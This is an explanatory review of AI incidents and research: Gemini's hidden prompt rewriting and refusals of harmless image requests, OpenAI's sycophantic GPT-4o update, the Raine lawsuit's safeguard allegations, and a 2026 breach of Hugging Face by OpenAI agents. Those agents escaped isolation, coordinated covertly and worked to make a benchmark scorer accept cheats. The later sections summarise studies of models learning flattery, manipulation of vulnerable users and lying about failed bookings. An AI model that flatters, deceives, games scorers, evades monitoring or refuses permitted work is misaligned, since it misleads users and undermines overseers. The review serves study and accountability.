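Raghavan named two faults. The tuning made no exception for cases that "should clearly not show a range", and over time the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, so it treated harmless requests as sensitive. The second fault is harder to understand because a trained model does not become more cautious merely through use. Google must have changed something, either by training new versions or by adjusting the instructions and filters around the model. If the change happened during development, Google could have caught it in tests before launch. Otherwise, it happened within three weeks of launch. The Reddit user's screenshots of 9 February include a refusal, so at least some of the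 caution was present by then.

Raghavan also did not explain why the word "white" led to refusals when "Chinese" did not. He gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that ought to work. Google may have trained a filter or the model to refuse racist requests, using many examples that mentioned white people, but this is a guess.

### How hidden words would change a picture

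Google might have trained the image model on many varied pictures of teachers, doctors and so on until it drew a range of people by default. That tendency could then have spread to subjects where it did not belong, much as references to goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

Prompt rewriting would instead change the request before it reaches the image model. Suppose a user types "a portrait of a medieval English king", and the chatbot follows a rule to add a randomly chosen ethnicity to any request that would show a person. It sends the image model "a portrait of a medieval English king, South Asian, wearing a crown". The image model correctly draws what this prompt describes, but the user sees only the original request and the picture, and so blames the image model.

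A rule that treats every group equally would often produce pictures with no white people. Suppose a user asks for a king, Gemini draws four pictures, and the rule picks the ethnicity in each picture at random from five, one of which is white. All four kings would be non-white in 41% of such requests (0.8⁴) and white in one of every 625. Users could easily conclude that the developer had forbidden white kings.

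A conditional rule would avoid the mistake, but the condition has to be the right one. The table compares three possible rules.

| Request | Always add an ethnicity | Add one if the user named none | Add one only if the setting also leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | A range of people | A range of people | A range of people |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Added word may contradict the request | Request unchanged | Request unchanged |
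| A medieval English king | False picture | False picture | Request unchanged |

The middle rule fails on the king because the user relied on the word "medieval" and never mentioned race. Ars Technica suggested that Google could instruct the system not to add diversity to historical subjects, which amounts to the last rule in the table. A language model's training covers enough history for it to apply that rule to kings, but other subjects are less clear. The Washington Post noted that there is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, and that several cardinals then considered contenders for the papacy were Black Africans.

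Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, gave the Post a third possibility besides training and rewriting. Google might have generated more pictures than it displayed, perhaps ten, and ranked those with darker-skinned people first. This could change the pictures of teachers a lot, but it would have little effect on those of medieval kings if the image model rarely made them non-white. If only 2% of its kings were non-white, a batch of ten would include four or more of them about 3 times in 100,000. Re-ranking would therefore almost never fill a set of four with non-white kings unless training had already made them common.

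### The evidence for rewriting

The best direct evidence that Gemini's system added words to prompts is a trick that users reported. They ended a request with "with a sign that says" and typed nothing after it, and words they had not typed sometimes appeared on the sign. In the example that circulated, a user asked for a historically accurate medieval English king, and the added words were "black african". Neither a trained preference for varied faces nor re-ranking would be likely to produce an ethnicity on a sign. The evidence is limited, however, because an image model has to invent something when a request leaves a sign unfinished, and nobody appears to have counted how often the trick worked. A good control would have been to ask for an empty room with a sign, where a rule about people should add nothing. Users could no longer try the trick on people after Google paused Gemini's generation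 of images of them.

Gemini's captions are weaker evidence, but they support the same conclusion. Know Your Meme reproduces several that introduced "diverse" American revolutionaries or soldiers of Oliver Cromwell's army. When a user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, Gemini declined and instead offered a written description incorporating "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. Something may have added those words to the request before the chatbot read it, or the chatbot may have invented the remark, as language models often do. Either way, Gemini had produced no picture, so this push towards diversity came from the text side of the system, not from Imagen 2.

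Some people asked Gemini itself. Ars Technica reported that someone on X claimed to have persuaded it to describe how it inserted terms, and judged the description consistent with how system prompts work. The description deserves little weight, for the same reason that Grok's explanations of itself do. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* also asked Gemini, which gave reasonable general arguments for rewriting prompts, but any chatbot could have produced them from general knowledge.

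Press analysis relied heavily on precedent. Platformer stated as fact that Gemini rewrote requests, and promoted an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss why it did so. The description was Platformer's own, so the announcement does not show that Hassabis accepted it. Ars Technica wrote more cautiously that Gemini "seems to" insert terms, and The Decoder wrote that Google "appears" to use a mechanism like DALL·E 3's. Mitchell suggested that Google "might" have rewritten requests. These opinions are informed, but they rest on the same pictures and the same knowledge of OpenAI's products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

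Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear* gives the most detailed account, which it attributes to unnamed people close to the project. According to them, Gemini sent image requests to a smaller language model used only to rewrite them. Google had trained this model using LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning, on examples written by another model that was following a diversity "preamble" several pages long. The smaller model turned a request for a car mechanic into a list of mechanics of different ethnicities and sexes, which then went to the image model. The system checked the prompts and the finished pictures against Google's other safety rules.

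Solana's account calls for caution because he was openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, his sources were anonymous, and he wrote after the rewriting theory had become common. He also described the image model as checking text and pictures for violations, a task that separate classifiers usually perform. But he could not have taken the detail about the training method from earlier coverage, and a critic had no obvious reason to invent it. His account is credible on the general design but less reliable on the particulars.

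If Solana's sources were right, Google used both training and rewriting, because it trained a tendency into a model that rewrote prompts. The word "tuned" would then have been accurate but not very informative. Adding an exception for history might also have taken longer than editing a sentence in a system prompt, since Google would have had to retrain the rewriter.

Someone with access to Imagen 2 could have settled which part was at fault by sending a few hundred historical requests both to Gemini and directly to Imagen 2, with rewriting switched off. If only Gemini's images showed non-white kings, the fault lay outside the image model, but if both sets did, the fault lay in the model's training. Google could also have shown users the text it sent to Imagen 2, as OpenAI by then did for customers using DALL·E 3.

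### OpenAI's image generators

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in 2022, when users complained that DALL·E 2 drew chief executives as white men. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique "applied at the system level" when a request described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". The company reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It did not give the starting rate or describe the technique.

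Users soon worked out that OpenAI was probably changing their prompts. The related topics listed under *DALLE3 highly biases characters wearing hijabs?* (2023) include a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum titled "OpenAI is changing users prompts to be more diverse", which had its last reply on 18 July 2022.

In the DALL·E 3 system card of October 2023, OpenAI was open about rewriting users' prompts. It had adopted its conditional rule for diversity after an early trial in which the model's pictures of people mostly showed young white women. The card also included failures. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park, the blurred background changed as well as the man. When the request was about tiny potato kings, the result included a Filipino man and a freckled white woman standing among the potato citizens.

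In the card, OpenAI also scored several designs against its own idea of good behaviour, on a scale that is meaningful only for comparison. The original instructions scored 60.8 and improved ones 64.0. Improved instructions followed by a second rewrite by a small fine-tuned model scored highest, at 77.1. OpenAI launched with the improved instructions alone because that design was simpler and faster. The highest-scoring design closely resembles the one that Solana's sources attributed to Google, so at least one other developer had built and tested something like what they described.

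Developers who used DALL·E 3 in their own software could see how their requests had been rewritten. Microsoft's customer documentation, *Prompt transformation*, explains that the system returns the rewritten request in a field called "revised_prompt". One user's rewritten request described a Hispanic boy on a farm with a South Asian mother, a Black father and a white younger brother. In *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, this user admitted not believing similar reports about Gemini because they "seemed too blatant to be real". The rule had evidently assigned each person an ethnicity regardless of how they were related.

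OpenAI's disclosure was also incomplete, because the card explained the practice without giving the wording of the instruction. In *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, users quoted a line they attributed to the system prompt, which began "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people", and one asked OpenAI to publish the rule so that customers could decide whether they wanted it. Still, a DALL-E 3 user who disliked a picture could read the rewritten request and find the cause within minutes, whereas Gemini's users had to look for it by putting blank signs in their pictures.

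The comparison strengthens the case that Google rewrote prompts. Users who suspected hidden words in 2022 were right about the kind of method OpenAI favoured, and Ars Technica noticed signs of something similar in Meta's image generator in December 2023. A competitor facing the same problem might well have chosen the same easy solution. Rewriting is therefore likely in Gemini, and the sign trick and Solana's sources make it more likely still, but none of this is confirmation from Google.

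### Bias and intent

Many critics believed the pictures reflected Google's politics. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, posted a cartoon that labelled Google's and OpenAI's path "Woke Racist". The psychologist Jordan Peterson accused Google of building a pro-diversity bias into the product. In *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees blamed a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence. Silver, in *Google abandoned "don't be evil"*, saw the pictures as clumsy social engineering and thought any company of Google's size should have checked what its model would do when asked to draw Nazis.

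Google said that people all over the world use Gemini, and that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. Image generators do have a bias to correct. The Washington Post found that another image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew only non-white people when asked for someone receiving social services, although 63% of American food-stamp recipients were white. Mitchell agreed about the bias but argued that companies should choose better training data instead of patching the results afterwards.

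These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Google deliberately pushed Gemini towards showing a range of people, as its staff acknowledged. Anyone there is very unlikely to have wanted images of Black Nazis, which embarrassed the company with every audience. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable and that the people responsible had probably lacked the time and resources to solve it. The refusals are harder to explain this way, because Gemini drew couples of several ethnicities but refused to draw white ones, and Google's post never explained the difference. Solana's sources also claimed that the team had been warned about "overdiversification" before launch. If so, Google knowingly released a flawed product, but that would not establish a political motive. The images alone cannot establish one either, because a careless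 rule and a partisan rule could produce the same images.

### The feature's return

On 26 February Hassabis said that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly" and hoped to restore it within a few weeks, Quartz reported. Six months later, in *New in Gemini*, dated 28 August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a newer model, Imagen 3. The feature would go first to paying subscribers and business customers, and only in English.

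The six-month delay is consistent with a fault in either a trained model or an instruction for rewriting prompts. Google could have edited an instruction in an afternoon, but it also replaced the image model and had good reason to test the new one at length after such a public embarrassment.

Google explained the new version's limits more clearly than how it had fixed the old one. According to a passage quoted by 9to5Google, Gemini would not create photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google credited the feature's return to "technical improvements", better evaluation sets, red-teaming and clear product principles, but did not say what the technical improvements were. Google Cloud's business customers can turn off prompt rewriting. After the August announcement, as in February, users of the Gemini app had no way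 to see what text the image model received.

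## What reporters, courts and outside investigators added

Google never confirmed how Gemini altered its users' requests, and outsiders could not force it to. OpenAI has faced closer scrutiny. Reporters interviewed dozens of its staff about the GPT-4o update, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company, and in 2026 it let outside researchers into its offices to examine a break-in by its own models.

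### The New York Times on the April 2025 update

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

OpenAI's postmortem of May 2025 had described a single update passing through review. According to the Times, engineers built many versions of the updated GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

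HH still had to pass a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told the Times that the team had thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway on 25 April.

| Question | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 | Comparison |
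|---|---|---|---|
| What did the A/B tests show? | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred HH and returned daily more often | The Times adds the return rate |
| What did expert testers report? | The model felt slightly off; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | HH prolonged conversations and overpraised users | Conflict, at least in emphasis |
| Why did OpenAI launch? | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics outweighed the vibe check | Agreement |
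| What went wrong in training? | Several changes combined, including user feedback | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked | Partial agreement |
| What replaced the update? | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | GG, a March version that was also sycophantic | Conflict in emphasis |

The disagreement about the testers is the most serious. A tester who objects to over-the-top validation is describing sycophancy, but a manager could record the objection as one about tone, which is how OpenAI's postmortem described some testers' concerns. The Slack channel is harder to explain this way. The Times mentions it before describing the launch but doesn't date it, so the team may have opened it to discuss sycophancy in general rather than HH in particular. Even then, the people whose job was to judge ChatGPT's manner had noticed sycophancy and called it that. The Decoder reported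 that management had overridden a warning, and that warning was very probably about this update.

The Times also helps to explain the "usage patterns" that OpenAI had listed among its A/B measurements without defining them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial inside the company. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson defended it by saying that people return to a useful product, but they may also return to a flattering one, so the return rate alone is not evidence of usefulness. The Times did not report how much more often HH's users came back.

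Choosing among several candidate models can favour flattery. Suppose five versions of a model are equally capable but differ slightly in how much they praise the user, and praise raises both ratings and return visits. The most popular version will then tend to be the most flattering, even if training never rewarded praise. In April OpenAI made such a choice after also training on thumbs-up clicks, so users' liking for praise could affect the model during both training and selection.

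GG, the version OpenAI restored, dated from late March. The Times confirmed that it was one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its description of GG as more balanced may have been fair in comparison with HH, but it left users unaware that GG was also sycophantic, though less so.

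The Times is more definite about the cause than OpenAI was. It reports that teams examined the ingredients of HH and "discovered the culprit", the excessive weight on exchanges that users had liked. This explanation omits memory and fresher data, which OpenAI had also suspected. But the article describes no experiment that ruled them out, so the firmer wording may only reflect what the staff had come to believe.

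### Warnings about heavy use

The Times also reported on some decisions that OpenAI's postmortem didn't cover. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them, and Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. At the time, the company's investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

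That month OpenAI also published research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although unhappiness may also lead people to use a chatbot more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees recalled that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the suggestion for months. When it listed such reminders among its safeguards in August, it did not mention the delay.

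In the same August post, OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. These statements are compatible, since a company can want more users without wanting each to stay longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. These documents show that usage was a commercial goal, but not that anyone chose HH because it flattered people.

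### What the Raine family alleged about the safeguards

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* contains detailed allegations about ChatGPT's classifiers. No court had established these allegations when the family made them.

The family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and uploaded image for risks such as self-harm. The system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but the system never stopped a conversation. The family notes that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text, and alleges that OpenAI chose not to block conversations about suicide in the same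 way.

It is not clear how the family obtained the scores. The complaint says OpenAI's systems "recorded" them, but it attributes at least one to the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers. The family's lawyers could have run Adam's messages through that service themselves. In that case, the scores would indicate what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what ChatGPT detected at the time.

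Judging messages one at a time ignores how often they recur. A filter set to react above 90% would have reacted to 6% of the flagged messages, and one set at 50% to 48%. If each of 20 flagged messages in a week had only a 10% chance of indicating real danger, and those chances were independent, the probability that at least one did so would be 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). One person's messages are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the weekly count would still be more informative than most of the individual scores. The family alleges, without citing a source, that OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations in this way.

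A stricter cut-off would not have caught everything either. According to the complaint, a photograph Adam sent on the day he died received a self-harm score of 0%. This fits OpenAI's admission that its classifiers sometimes rated content as less serious than it was.

OpenAI's description of its safeguards explains how high scores could have had no visible effect. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that classifiers automatically block responses that go against the model's safety training. Such a filter could let an alarming message from the user pass if it classified the reply as acceptable. The post described human review for users who threatened others, but no equivalent for users who might harm themselves. OpenAI also wrote that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect privacy. This account and the Times's finding that the company wasn't searching for signs of self-harm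 that spring make it plausible that ChatGPT generated warnings that nobody read. The family's stronger claim, that OpenAI detected the crisis and put engagement first, would need evidence about what its staff knew.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI relaxed its rules for the model twice. It says ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm until 8 May 2024, when OpenAI instructed it to give users "a space … to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. It alleges that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". OpenAI dates the first change earlier, writing that it had trained its models to respond to self-harm with supportive language since early 2023. The family sees a commercial motive in the changes, but the wording alone can't prove one, because a developer might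 also worry that a flat refusal would leave a distressed person with no help.

OpenAI replied in court in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that he had described risk factors going back years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That count does not contradict the family's main allegation, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still give harmful replies. OpenAI had described a failure of that kind in August.

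Both sides selected from the same conversations. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted portions that needed more context, and said it had given the transcripts to the court under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. If the court allows it, the lawsuit could therefore make public evidence that OpenAI would not have included in a postmortem. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* described the case as ongoing in March 2026.

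### Long conversations and a change of model

OpenAI published its August post on the day the Raines sued. The company said it had planned to write more about emotional distress after its next major update, but published sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases."

The post's most important admission was that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. As an example, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but didn't give a date. The Raines argue that the company had been hiding a known danger, but OpenAI didn't say in the post whether it knew of the danger before Adam died.

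The Raines cite test scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% in single-message tests and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. These figures are stronger evidence than most of the complaint because they come from OpenAI. They don't isolate the effect of conversation length, though, since the newer, multi-turn test may also have used harder requests.

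In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found a similar weakness in GPT-5 when they compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had made "meaningful improvements" in long conversations. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also claimed, based on its own measurement, that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI was still announcing new safeguards for risks that emerge gradually.

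In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed, after users had noticed, that it was sending some sensitive messages to a different model. The August post had not mentioned this step, which OpenAI may have introduced afterwards. A safety score for GPT-4o therefore does not apply to the answer a distressed GPT-4o user receives if the system passes the message to another model. Users could detect the switch from the replies, but only OpenAI knew which messages triggered it.

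### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an internal research model that the public could not use. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was operating "under reduced safeguards".

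In July, OpenAI promised a technical report. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general wrote in August to call for more details. Their letter came after the promise, so it was not the reason for the report, but it may have influenced the contents. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, the same day two outside research groups published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

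The report revealed that OpenAI had received earlier warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had noticed in late May that agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) were reaching the internet without permission and that one was using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity connected with the board. On-call staff investigated and decided the test did not need to stop. The period that outside investigators later examined began ten days after that. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI as conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

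In June, the monitoring tool worked, but people misjudged its alert. As with GPT-4o, staff had noticed something odd and the company carried on. Monitoring was also incomplete. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, found significant gaps in both monitoring and governance. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later tried its automatic review system on records of the attack and concluded that the system "would have flagged" many of the dangerous things the models did. The conditional wording implies that the system had not been checking those actions as they happened.

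OpenAI promised that new monitoring would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and that the work would pause automatically if the problem remained unresolved. It also promised to run its own safety benchmarks on models it does not release. The automatic pause would help if staff overlooked an alert. It might not have helped on 27 June, when staff looked into the alert and reached the wrong conclusion, because the system might have treated the problem as resolved.

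The Next Web reported that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. As with the similar flaws reported in Anthropic's audit, this doesn't establish how much such rewards contributed to the attack.

OpenAI also reported that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. The word "can" suggests that this was a favourable result, and a hundredfold fall could be from 30% to 0.3% or from 0.3% to 0.003%. Even so, the estimate suggests that the runtime layer can contribute a great deal to safety. A model that behaves well in ChatGPT may therefore behave much worse in an internal test with other software and instructions.

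### On what terms outsiders investigated

In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. The security firm CrowdStrike was already helping to check what the models had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks.

beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's statement of the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood working as a contractor for METR, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The company therefore had some power to redact, but readers could learn where it had affected the findings. METR took no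 payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Even if all three investigators were present for all six days, each would have had to review about 3,900 messages a day to read them all, so they must have relied heavily on sampling or automated searches.

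The outside investigations suggested a different motive from the one first reported. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the agents as breaking in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarised days of coordinated effort to make the scorer accept cheats. Studying the scorer helps an agent get credit for incorrect answers, which is closer to reward hacking than stealing correct ones and fits OpenAI's finding about its training.

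METR also published more of the raw evidence than OpenAI. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticised OpenAI's report because, unlike METR's, it contained essentially no verbatim reasoning by the models or by the company's employees. Such quotations can show differences between agents that totals hide. For example, one agent quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of METR's report with readers' comments, judged another agent's activity malicious and stayed out of it. However, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, so investigators could not assume that a transcript showed what an agent had done.

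The most important restriction was the period in scope, which Greenblatt noted OpenAI had defined as 7 to 13 July. METR confirmed that it had concentrated mostly on those days. The warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so readers have an outside account of how the agents behaved but rely largely on OpenAI to explain why its staff let the test continue.

One reader commenting on METR's report blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and argued that if companies refused, legislation should require it after sufficiently serious incidents. This is one person's opinion, but the limit on dates supports it. A crash investigator would expect to examine the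 warnings before an accident and would not let the airline choose which week to study. However, OpenAI had no evident obligation to admit anyone, and three researchers with six days' access corrected the public account of the motive.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers or at least with their review. It wants investigators to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. In six days spent mainly on the events of one week, investigators could identify motives much better than they could explain their origins. To trace a motive back through training, they would presumably also need the training environments, the reward signals and earlier versions of the model.

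## Experiments that test the stated causes

Researchers who can't inspect a company's reward signals or earlier models can still build a suspected cause into their own model and observe the result. Published experiments are highly relevant to OpenAI's claim that user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They are less relevant to its account of how the goblins spread, and barely relevant to xAI's claim that a few instructions turned Grok hateful.

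### Do human ratings favour agreement?

The idea that ratings teach flattery predates the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the answer they preferred. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about 6%, but agreement with the user was consistently among the most influential. People also favoured truthful answers.

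The researchers then tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared the model's score for a reply that persuasively agreed with the user with its scores for replies that corrected the user. The sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

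Optimizing for these scores had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave increasingly biased feedback on writing that users said they liked and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of users' mistakes. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't have been the only cause.

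Later work has narrowed the claim about ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where the user deserved agreement. Human raters therefore seem to favor undeserved agreement on some subjects and in some datasets, but much less elsewhere.

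Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a partial bias of this kind grows during training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They considered questions on which the user is wrong, and compared the scores of answers that agree with the scores of answers that correct. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has one score and every correcting answer has another. Their result then reduces to:

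odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the agreeing score minus the correcting score, and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). If β × gap is 1, training raises the rate to 40%, and doubling β raises it to 65%. If correcting answers score higher by the same margin, training with the original β lowers the rate to 8%. The result also depends on the starting rate. A model that agreed only 0.1% of the time would rise to just 0.3% when β × gap is 1. GPT-4o was already somewhat sycophantic before the April 2025 update, so even a modest change in its rewards could have had a visible effect.

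Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the best-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. This may explain the mixed results for Claude 2, since the same reward model can encourage sycophancy on some questions and discourage it on others.

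Shapira and colleagues suspect, as Schulman does, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, but they did not test this.

### Training models on users' approval

Some months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They had language models play users who rated answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. After each round, they trained the model towards the answers the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked. They trained on individually rated answers, as Lambert supposed OpenAI had.

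When every simulated user rewarded the model for indulging them, it learned within a few rounds to encourage violence, theft and drug use, and to endorse extreme political views. It also told users that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

The researchers then made only a few users exploitable. In simulated therapy sessions, background notes described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while it treated everyone else appropriately. It also learned to do this when the notes did not call those users gullible. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in the spring of 2025 would have been about 10 million people.

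Two obvious fixes worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training mix, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy sessions, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

GPT-4o flattered far more than a few gullible people, and a newer experiment may explain why. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reactions served as the reward. They varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half, without telling the model which users these were. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum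 where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster is to blame. Readers had blamed half of the posters.

Before training, the model cleared 34% of the people at fault, meaning that it told them they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left the rate at 34% to 36%, and each ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. The model could still distinguish, at least as well as before, between posters who were at fault and posters who were not, but it cleared more people in both groups. The rate rose almost as much for people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were in the wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points).

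When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly flattered the users seeking validation and became stricter with the others. This fits the result of Williams and colleagues, whose model could also identify the users who rewarded indulgence. A model that can't identify these users can please them only by being more lenient with everyone. ChatGPT's memory gave GPT-4o clues about some users but not others, so a reward based on thumbs ratings could have led to both targeted flattery and general leniency.

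A more neutral grader might not have prevented this. Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' reactions with ratings from a model that read the whole conversation but was not told what the user wanted. This reduced the effect by at most a quarter, probably because the conversation still showed whether the user sounded pleased.

Standard tests also missed most of the damage in both experiments. The Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored within about four points of the original on an established sycophancy benchmark, but the rate at which they cleared people who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before launch may therefore achieve little unless the tests distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement.

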